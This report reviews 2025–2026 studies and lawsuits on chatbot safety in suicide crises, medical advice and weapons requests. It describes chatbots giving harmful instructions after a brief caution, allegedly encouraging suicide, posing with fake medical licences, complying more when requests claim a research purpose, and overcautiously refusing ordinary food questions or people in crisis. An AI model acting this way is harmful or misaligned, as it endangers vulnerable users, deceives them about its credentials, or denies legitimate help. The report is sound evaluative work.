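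Schoene and Canca (2025) found that presenting a request as hypothetical or academic often changed chatbots' answers. In a November 2025 assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Common Sense Media found that chatbots often gave appropriate scripted replies in brief exchanges but did much worse in longer ones.

### An audit of five models

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) took its test messages from 12 existing public datasets, which include counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted 2,044 messages into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" group. It classed 60% as "no crisis", so only part of the test involved crisis messages. It classed 19% as expressing suicidal thoughts and 7% as concerning self-harm.

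Five models answered each message three times. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience. The table shows how often each model's answers scored 1.

| Model | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
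| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look low partly because most of the messages were harmless. For the four models with an exact figure, the rate of harmful answers to messages about self-harm was four to six times the overall rate. Grok 4 Fast gave harmful answers to messages about suicidal thoughts 6.4% of the time, and GPT-5 nano did so 0.35% of the time. Messages about suicide and self-harm made up a quarter of the test but accounted for about 85% of Grok 4 Fast's harmful answers.

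Most models responded well when a person said outright that they were in crisis. They did worse when the person only hinted at it or asked for information, such as about methods, without giving a reason. The evidence for this contrast is mainly examples, but the contrast fits the way these models work. A model that could label such a message as a sign of crisis when used as a classifier often gave a neutral and technically accurate answer to the same sort of message when used as a chatbot, with little or no attempt to find out whether the person was safe.

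When Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout gave harmful answers, they often opened with a brief caution and then gave detailed instructions. GPT-4o mini had the opposite fault, often telling people in crisis that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed. Such replies typically scored 3.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. GPT-5 nano's 0.26% is 16 answers out of 6,132. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time. It was also judging its own answers alongside those of its competitors. The gap between Grok 4 Fast and the others is too large for these problems to explain. All five models came out in 2024 or 2025, several are small, cheap versions, and newer models have since overtaken them.

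### Transluce's comparison of old and new models

By May 2026, dangerous answers to prompts about suicide had become uncommon among the leading chatbots. Axios reported that when mpathic tested six major models, they struggled most with risk that appeared subtly or built up over a long conversation. Measuring how much had changed requires testing old and new models with the same users, which is impossible with real people because they never repeat a conversation exactly.

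Transluce tested chatbots with simulated users and published the results on 31 August 2026. It tested 77 variants, each a model in a particular configuration, released between May 2024 and July 2026 by about eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, each about 20 messages long. If the conversations were evenly spread, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each user.

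Automated judges then checked the conversations for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined these with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Seven of the behaviours, including endorsing suicide, have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are exploratory, and clinicians may reasonably disagree about whether some of them are harmful.

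According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, the anonymised data behind the simulated users came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which scanned their own users' chats and shared patterns but not conversations. Transluce therefore relied on two of the companies it was testing for information about how people really use chatbots. It has published the transcripts, the user profiles, the judges' results and a template of its legal agreements with both companies and Google DeepMind, so outsiders can check most of the remaining steps.

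Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users to human support much more often than older ones did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less. A model reinforces a delusion if, for example, it agrees with a user that strangers are sending coded messages or helps to decode them. The newest models did this in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

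Even the worst of the newest models had about half the rate of the best of those three older ones. But the newest models' rates ranged from 2% to 36%, so two people who pick different up-to-date chatbots may get very different treatment. A behaviour that occurs 36% of the time is also common enough to detect without a huge test.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the older models, because Transluce could reach them only through the API. The developers had removed them from their consumer apps, where other safeguards might have changed the results. But testing through the API makes it more likely that the improvement is in the models themselves. Safety tuning is the obvious explanation but probably not the only one, since the newer models are also more capable in general and may be better at working out what a user means.

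"Almost no cases" doesn't rule out rare failures. If a variant never encouraged suicide in 650 conversations, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.5%. The true bound is higher, because some users appear more than once and some weren't suicidal. Transluce has good evidence of a large fall in failures, but much weaker evidence about failures that occur once in several thousand conversations.

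### Farewell notes and fiction

The remaining problems often arise when a user presents the situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, which Transluce classes as a grey area. Transluce also found a few cases where models helped someone prepare for death, for instance by working on farewell notes to loved ones.

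Nearly every such request has an innocent version, such as a letter from a terminally ill parent to their children. Banning the whole subject would deny that parent help, but checking only the latest message would overlook despair the user described ten messages earlier. The model has to connect the task with what the user has already told it. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task."

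While working on the study, Schwettmann came across a case of this outside it. A friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend, including Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

Chatbots now often give help and harmful content in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and still write the suicide note they asked for, where older models were more likely to write it without expressing concern. This is an improvement, since the user at least sees a crisis line, but it also makes failures easier to miss. An automated judge that only checks for a crisis line would pass the reply, and a hurried human rater might too, even though it contains everything the user asked for.

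OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work to do. Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they can improve, and Google said Gemini continues to improve. Schwettmann thinks no developer will build a perfect model, so the solution is to anticipate the failures.

### Noticing a crisis and acting on it

Transluce mostly counted things that a model did. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, a test from the data company Scale AI, looked more closely at what models leave out. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also settled the criteria for a good reply to each one, usually by heavily revising a language model's draft. There are 6,901 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation, and each has a weight from 1 to 20. The score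 for a reply is

S = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of all the weights)

A reply that meets two criteria, weighted 20 and 10, and misses a third, weighted 10, scores 30/40, or 75%. Three language models judged whether each criterion was met, and the majority decided. Their verdicts agreed with those of individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

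Rein and colleagues tested 25 models in this way. The best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Reference answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, though only the clinicians could see the criteria. Models were better at holding back than at the things a crisis counsellor actively does. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for not moralising, but only 70.3% of those for pointing to useful resources and 46% of those for calming the situation.

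The most striking figure in the study is easy to misread. Rein and colleagues took the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis and calculated

G = P(the reply misses at least one resource criterion | it meets every recognition criterion)

Across all the models and repeats, models missed a resource criterion in 12,824 of the 36,337 such conversations, so G is 35.3%. Some of those replies may still have given a referral, because a resource criterion may call for a particular crisis service or safety step, and a reply that offers a general helpline can miss it.

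Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these conversations. In 77%, the model named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 18%, the final reply offered no route to human help, though in most of those an earlier reply had. In 5.5%, the model never offered one. Applied to the 35.3%, that rate means about 2% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis contained no referral.

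Two per cent is far less alarming than 35%, but it's the failure rate among people the model had correctly identified as being in crisis. It also leaves out the conversations in which recognition fell short, which were about a third of the total, based on 25 models each making three attempts at the 713 conversations that had both kinds of criteria. Many of these shortfalls were probably minor. For instance, the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the person's distress or can show understanding in other ways.

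Models did only slightly better when the danger was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the simulated user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when they were already acting. Scores were also nearly the same for adults and users under 18. Models scored somewhat lower in conversations, most of which had three turns, than on single messages.

Rein and colleagues tested why models leave these things out. They showed 22 of the models two replies, one of the model's own that had missed a criterion and one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send, without revealing which reply was the model's. They then showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. Weighted by importance, in 85% of the failures the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion but hadn't considered it the better message. In only 4% could the model not tell the two apart.

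If models can recognise a good crisis reply but favour another, developers could in principle use safety tuning to reward the missing behaviour. More tuning might achieve little if models lacked the ability to write such a reply, but for each weak point, at least one model already does well. Still, choosing between two finished replies is different from writing one. When given their own explanation of what had been missing, the models wrote a new reply that met the criterion only 53% of the time.

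Some of the models' choices may also have been reasonable. In 39% of their explanations about resources, the models described leaving the item out as correct. They chose the alternative response 34% of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10% when a clinician did, so they rejected the clinicians' responses partly because of the writing. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the clinicians have better judgement in these cases.

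The ranking may partly reflect length, because longer replies tend to meet more criteria. The model that ranked first in five of the seven areas wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice the typical length, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long. The criteria are also written around American crisis services, so a high score is weak evidence that a reply would help someone outside the United States.

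One model in the study returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34% when the user was becoming more agitated but less than 1% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. A test that rewarded refusal would have scored every empty reply as a success.

### How simulated users differ from patients

Both of these large tests used invented users. Transluce's could react to what the model said, while DistressBench's followed a fixed script.

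*The Average Patient* (2026) measured how closely language models that play psychiatric patients resemble real ones. It mainly used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two people can have the same total but very different answers. Someone who rates three symptoms at 3 and the rest at 0 has a total of 9, and so does someone who rates all nine at 1. The researchers measured how much two such patients differ by adding up the gaps between their ratings for each symptom, which in this example gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 12.

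Across eight questionnaires and 17 models, simulated patients differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score. On the PHQ-9, real people with high totals answered "not at all" 10% to 15% of the time, while the models did so at most 4.5% of the time. The models' scores were also too high. A model playing someone with mild depression had a median total of 12, which is in the moderate range. Students told to fake an injury for money gave more realistic patterns of answers than any of the models.

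The explanation offered in *The Average Patient* is that a model answers each question at the level typical of the condition it has to play. Simulated patients can differ only through the details in their instructions or through randomness in their answers. If X is the full set of answers, X_k the answer to question k and Π the instructions, then

H(X) ≤ H(Π) + Σ H(X_k | Π)

where H is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Instructions that name one of four levels of severity contribute at most 2 bits. A set of 157 different profiles, the number Transluce used, could contribute up to 7.3 bits, which is enough to make every user different, but only if the model playing the user acts on the details. In the study, detailed profiles from two published simulators reduced the sameness without removing it. Giving the model a real patient's pattern of symptoms to put into words worked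 better and restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

The study didn't examine Transluce's simulated users, which draw on data about real conversations and may be more varied. A set of simulated users could cover the typical crisis many times over and leave out unusual ones. A model that responds well to a typical suicidal user could still fail a person who sleeps and eats normally, makes jokes and mentions a suicide plan once. Simulated users can also make a model look less safe than it is, since a user with every symptom at once may be an unfairly confusing test.

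Researchers can use simulated users to test what a chatbot writes, how this differs between models and whether it changes after an update. But because no real person is at risk, even a perfectly realistic simulation can't show whether a chatbot's help with a farewell note makes a death more likely, or whether a crisis line at the end of a reply leads anyone to call.

### The Raine case and the question of cause

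In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life and had offered to help him write a farewell note. In its response to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

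*We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* (Mills Rodrigo, June 2026) still described the claim as an allegation. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and other companies face several lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot.

The two sides' accounts of what ChatGPT wrote could both be true. Transluce's results show that a chatbot can recommend help and supply harmful material in the same reply, so 100 referrals wouldn't rule out encouragement elsewhere in the conversation. Even proof of encouragement wouldn't settle whether it caused the death. ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o at the time, one of the older models that did so badly in Transluce's test, and a judgment about its answers would have little bearing on the models that have replaced it.

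Unlike a simulation, a case like this can show what a real teenager wrote over months, which safeguards activated and what the company knew. But it can't show how common such conversations are, because lawyers choose cases in which the harm is severe and the transcript survives. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and most will never appear in any public record.

The number of deaths among users can't settle the matter either. More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to figures Arnaiz-Rodriguez cites. At the average rate for the world's eight billion people, about 90,000 out of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have discussed their plans with it beforehand. The real number may be quite different, because users differ from the world's population in age, country and health.

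On these assumptions, ChatGPT would cause about 900 additional deaths a year if it raised the risk by 1%, or prevent about as many if it lowered the risk by 1%. Neither effect would show up in a few dozen lawsuits or in national statistics. To detect either, researchers would have to follow many people who use chatbots differently but are otherwise similar. They could also randomly assign users different versions of a safeguard and measure something more common than death, such as whether users contact a crisis service.

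## Do chatbots still give medical advice that needs a clinician?

Chatbots still give this kind of advice every day, and developers mostly want them to answer health questions. OpenAI data in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* show that about 25% of ChatGPT's then 800 million weekly users (200 million people) sent a health-related message each week, and 5% (40 million) sent one every day. Because developers permit so much of this use, we learn little from how often chatbots refuse. It matters more whether the answer suits the person who asked and sends them to a clinician when they need one.

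### What the law forbids

A chatbot that explains what a blood thinner does is giving general health information, as a leaflet would. If it tells a user to stop taking the drug before a dental appointment, it is giving personal advice, because the right answer depends on that user's heart, kidneys and other medicines. If it claims to be a cardiologist, it is posing as a licensed professional, even if its information is sound. A chatbot can also give dangerous personal advice without claiming any credentials.

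California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any person's physical or mental condition without a licence. Penalties include a fine of up to $10,000. The law covers personal advice but fairly clearly not general information. Legislators wrote this old law with human quacks in mind, and courts still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer can count as a diagnosis and, if so, whether the company that built the chatbot has practised medicine.

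The California Legislature's newer *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies the state's existing bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, if the AI's advertising or functions use those titles. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each prohibited use is a separate violation. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from giving health advice, including harmful advice, if it is clear that the advice comes from a chatbot.

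AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the professional licensing boards enforce it. According to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the board may investigate chatbots and respond with cease-and-desist letters, citations or formal discipline. Much of that guidance is for psychologists who use AI in their practice, but the statute also covers technology companies. Some states have gone further than California. By November 2026, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder (2026) in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*.

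On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create fictional characters and chat with them. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* explains that the state is relying on its decades-old Medical Practice Act rather than a new law. Under the act, the state can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was hurt, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

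The state's main example is a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the character brought up depression, offered to book an assessment and said that, as a doctor, it could judge whether medication might help. The lawsuit also says it claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a fake licence number. The Shapiro Administration asked for a preliminary injunction to stop such characters from posing as licensed professionals. The court hadn't ruled on the allegations when the law firm Duane Morris wrote about them.

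Character.AI isn't unusual in this. The news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*). A reporter chose or created a doctor character on each site, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five of the sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked for one. The test shows that these five products will support a role-play with false credentials, but not how often chatbots claim to be doctors unprompted, because the reporter had set up the fiction.

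### The Rosenthal suit

In October 2026 David Rosenthal, a Washington man, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he says he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting the chatbot.

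Choosing a drug and setting its dose is about as close to prescribing as a chatbot can come. AB 489 probably won't help Rosenthal much, since it took effect after he was hospitalized and mainly concerns false credentials. The older ban on unlicensed practice fits his allegations better. He may still struggle to prove that the advice caused his breakdown, because people who look for psychiatric medication are often already unwell. Simply referring him to a doctor might not have been enough, because he already had one and complains that ChatGPT sided with him against that doctor.

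OpenAI usually defends itself by saying that ChatGPT isn't a replacement for a clinician. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said so in July when Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, brought a similar suit, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Winters had uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o then diagnosed him with dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate), wrote him a personal recovery plan and convinced him that seeking medical care could kill him. In July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. His doctors attributed it to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

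If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's defence describes what the company intended but doesn't address what the product did. Unlicensed practice depends on conduct, so a person who diagnosed and treated strangers couldn't escape the law by saying they never meant to replace a doctor. A better defence would be that software doesn't practise medicine, or that users chose to rely on it.

Other families also allege that ChatGPT's advice amounted to the unlicensed practice of medicine. The parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, allege that it recommended drug doses to him (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

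OpenAI told Scripps News that, in the Nelson case, ChatGPT at first declined to give guidance on substance abuse and answered only after further prompts. The company told CBS News that the version Nelson used is no longer available. In the other three cases, the plaintiffs say a chatbot accepted the role of adviser and gave bad advice.

### The disappearing disclaimer

The Winters complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers became less frequent over time, according to ArentFox Schiff. There has been a similar decline from one generation of models to the next.

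In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou searched models' answers for disclaimer phrases. They put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, and gave those that could read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. For the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

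The study counted only statements about the AI's own limits, not advice to see a doctor, so the fall in that count doesn't mean that models stopped referring people. A referral is usually more useful than a disclaimer like "I am not a doctor", which applies to every answer a chatbot gives and so can't help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers also had a reason to cut these disclaimers, since users learn to skip a warning that appears every time.

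The 2022 models reminded some users that nobody had checked the answer. By 2025, models sounded more authoritative and almost never gave that reminder. A chatbot's stated confidence is no substitute for it, because chatbots can be confident when they are wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots how sure they were when judging the urgency of psychiatric cases. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they underestimated an emergency.

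### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Users can connect wearable devices or upload laboratory results for it to explain. Within weeks, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether it could judge how urgently a patient needed care, which clinicians call triage.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. Each case had 16 versions, giving 960 answers in total. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, barriers to care and whether the symptoms were played down. ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than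 the patient needed. These included patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and patients whose breathing was about to fail. It advised them to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that playing down the symptoms shifted ChatGPT's advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. As a hypothetical example, if a plain description had a 10% chance of getting advice that wasn't urgent enough, that odds ratio would raise the chance to about 57%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. Mount Sinai also reports that ChatGPT's suicide crisis alerts appeared inconsistently.

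The 52% figure that made headlines rests on very few cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reanalyzed the released data and found that only four of the 60 descriptions were unambiguous emergencies. Two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, and one of each pair included objective data. ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each description, and 33 of the 64 answers were wrong. The 52% must therefore exclude the strokes and severe allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled well. The errors are serious, because sending someone with ketoacidosis home for a day or two could kill them. But two conditions can't show what share of all emergencies the product would miss.

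The same critique questions the form of the test. For the critique, researchers rewrote all 60 descriptions as messages a patient might send, and a doctor who hadn't seen any of the models' answers checked the rewrites. The models replied in free text, and two other language models placed each reply on the original urgency scale. The critique concludes that the number of failures recorded depends on the test's format as well as the model's ability. This is plausible, since patients don't write like medical exams. But realistic messages could also lead to more failures, because real patients leave out things that an exam question would include.

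Other studies found better results. In the psychiatric study, 15 leading chatbots made a total of 23 under-triage errors. If a quarter of the 1,665 rated answers concerned emergencies, the error rate would be about 5.5%. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool made for doctors tended to err towards caution. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. Together these results make it hard to argue that language models in general miss half of all emergencies. One consumer product did badly on two dangerous conditions early in 2026, and OpenAI has since released a new generation of models.

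### Questions about food from people with eating disorders

A question about what to eat is usually harmless, but it may not be if the person asking has an eating disorder. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) built 11,712 messages to test whether models notice the difference. Each message combined a request with context disclosed by the user. Risky contexts included a mention of an eating disorder or a misleading claim, such as that the user was a health professional or was asking for a friend. Risky requests were for things like a very restrictive meal plan.

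The study used Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, three small models from 2024 whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows how often each one refused outright, according to an automatic classifier.

| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Risky | Neutral | 45.9% | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Risky | Risky | 69.5% | 82.9% | 96.6% |

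The models reacted much more to what users disclosed about themselves than to what they requested. Gemma almost always refused to answer an ordinary food question from someone who named an eating disorder, but almost never refused to give a restrictive meal plan to someone who didn't name one. People with eating disorders often hide them, so the users most at risk could get the plan by leaving out the diagnosis. Qwen became substantially more compliant when a user claimed professional authority, while Gemma still mostly refused.

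A clinician specialising in eating disorders then rated 268 of the replies and judged 44.7% of them safe. When a risky request came with a neutral context, she judged 15 of the 21 replies she rated from each model (71%) unsafe. Even when nothing in the message was risky, she judged about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama unsafe, compared with 4% for Qwen. She rated every full refusal as safe, but the clinicians the team consulted warned that a good reply has to balance safety with empathy.

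When the chatbots failed, they usually gave the dietary advice with no warning. Some replies opened with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist and then gave the advice anyway, but these were rare. When both the context and the request were risky, they made up about 0.1% of replies from Gemma and Llama and none from Qwen.

The classifier may have overstated how often Qwen refused. It found that Qwen refused 46% of neutral requests and 70% of risky ones when the context was risky, but none of the 45 Qwen replies to such messages in the clinician's sample appears as a full refusal. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so either the classifier counted some advice as refusal or the sample wasn't typical. The clinician was also the only rater and one of the study's authors. The models are small and old, and the results can't be carried over to ChatGPT or Claude. The study is most useful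 for its design, which separates what the user reveals from what the user wants.

### Evidence of benefit

Developers have good reasons to let chatbots answer health questions. Many people can't afford a doctor or see one quickly, and the quality of the answers has risen fast. On HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark whose scoring criteria 262 doctors helped write, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, scored 60%. OpenAI made both the test and the models, but that can't explain much of such a large rise.

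The best evidence from real care comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), which followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their decisions in the background and alerted them when something looked wrong. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI took part in the study. All of the tool's advice went through a clinician, who could examine the patient and ignore the advice.

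Chatbots did not help ordinary people assess medical scenarios in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and were no better than the control group at either task.

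### Refusal, accuracy or missing context

That fall from 95% to under 35% is the best clue that the advice goes wrong in the conversation with the user, since the models had the medical knowledge. Participants often left out symptoms that the written scenario contained, and they also failed to pick the right suggestion out of the reply. A doctor asks questions to find missing symptoms, but in OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench results, models were weaker at seeking missing context than at referring emergencies.

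Most of the other evidence supports this. In the psychiatric study, every message had to contain all the facts needed for the right answer, and there were few errors. In the eating-disorder study, advice on ordinary food questions was mostly safe when the context was neutral, but most of the advice from Qwen and Llama was unsafe when the context was risky. A user can easily leave that context out. Failures to refuse also matter, although most health questions deserve an answer. Replies to risky food requests were mostly unsafe even in a neutral context, and Nelson wanted something the model was supposed to withhold.

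Missing context can't explain all of these failures. ChatGPT Health was given the relevant symptoms of ketoacidosis and still recommended waiting, and Winters says he uploaded his medical records. In both cases, the chatbot allegedly gave important facts too little weight, especially when the user or the description made the problem sound minor. A more accurate model should do better here, provided it doesn't also learn to agree with whatever the patient already believes.

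Safety tuning can address missing context only if the scoring rule rewards a chatbot for asking a question before it answers. Most of the tests described here score one reply to one complete message. A model that asks how long the patient has been vomiting would get no credit on those tests, even though a patient with ketoacidosis might need that question most.

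## Do chatbots still help with weapons and attacks?

Some chatbots still help with weapons and attacks. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best chatbots refused most requests for such help and the worst refused almost none. Refusal rates are more informative here than for medicine, because a chatbot should refuse most of these requests but answer most medical questions. It is harder to work out how much the answers would help an attacker who also has a search engine.

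### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

The broadest recent test comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the benchmark's launch on 1 July, reports results for 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each test was a single prompt in English, with no follow-up. If the 2,500 is the total across all the models, as it appears to be, each model gave about 90 answers, which is too few to rank models with similar scores.

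The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A judge that read only the opening lines would have put the refusal rate at 72%. About a third of all the answers gave usable uplift. The testers measured uplift by running equivalent web searches and grading how much each answer added to what a competent person could have found in a similar time.

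Two of the 27 models were open-weight models whose safety tuning other people had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the share of answers that gave uplift would fall from a third to about 28%, assuming every model received the same number of prompts and nearly all of the two models' compliance counted as uplift. Most of the other models were open-weight too, and some were small, so the average is a poor guide to any one popular chatbot. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Falcon3 may have ranked well partly because of its limited ability, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift. The two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the two altered models.

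The testers also varied the reason given for each request while keeping the technical content the same. One version stated a wish to cause harm, another gave no purpose, and a third claimed to come from a researcher. Compliance was 17% when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42% when it looked like research. Leaving out the two altered models would lower these figures to roughly 11% and 38%. The higher figure is more relevant to a careful attacker, who can easily claim to be a researcher. The lower figure is also disturbing, because those prompts had announced a harmful purpose.

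Refusals also depended heavily on the weapon. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Some of this gap is reasonable, since people buy kitchen knives and hunting rifles legally and most questions about them are innocent. But the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons is not, because they have hardly any innocent use and can kill many people at once. Developers probably concentrated on the most familiar dangers, so requests about improvised chemical weapons are probably rarer in the training set than requests about bombs and have less weight. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats.

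Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative floor because it asked each question only once and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. The first reason is sound, since a real user can keep asking. The second is weaker, because models might do better or worse on the other 125. The German broadcaster DW describes the organisation as a watchdog supported by the United Nations counter-terrorism directorate. Tech Against Terrorism funded the benchmark itself and offers to help developers with this kind of testing, so it isn't a completely disinterested judge of how much more testing they need.

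### Ten chatbots and a fictional 13-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN published a test in March 2026 that was closer to an ordinary conversation. Their testers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and synagogue bombings.

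Each conversation had four messages. The first two suggested that the user had violence in mind, for instance by mentioning revenge on bullies and then asking about famous school shooters. The last two asked for practical help. The testers ran each of the 18 scenarios twice and scored the answers to both requests for help, so each of the ten chatbots gave 72 scored answers, for a total of 720. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* says the experiment is not huge and doubts its statistical rigour. With 72 answers, the margin of error for one chatbot is about 11 percentage points, and probably wider because the scenarios were repeated.

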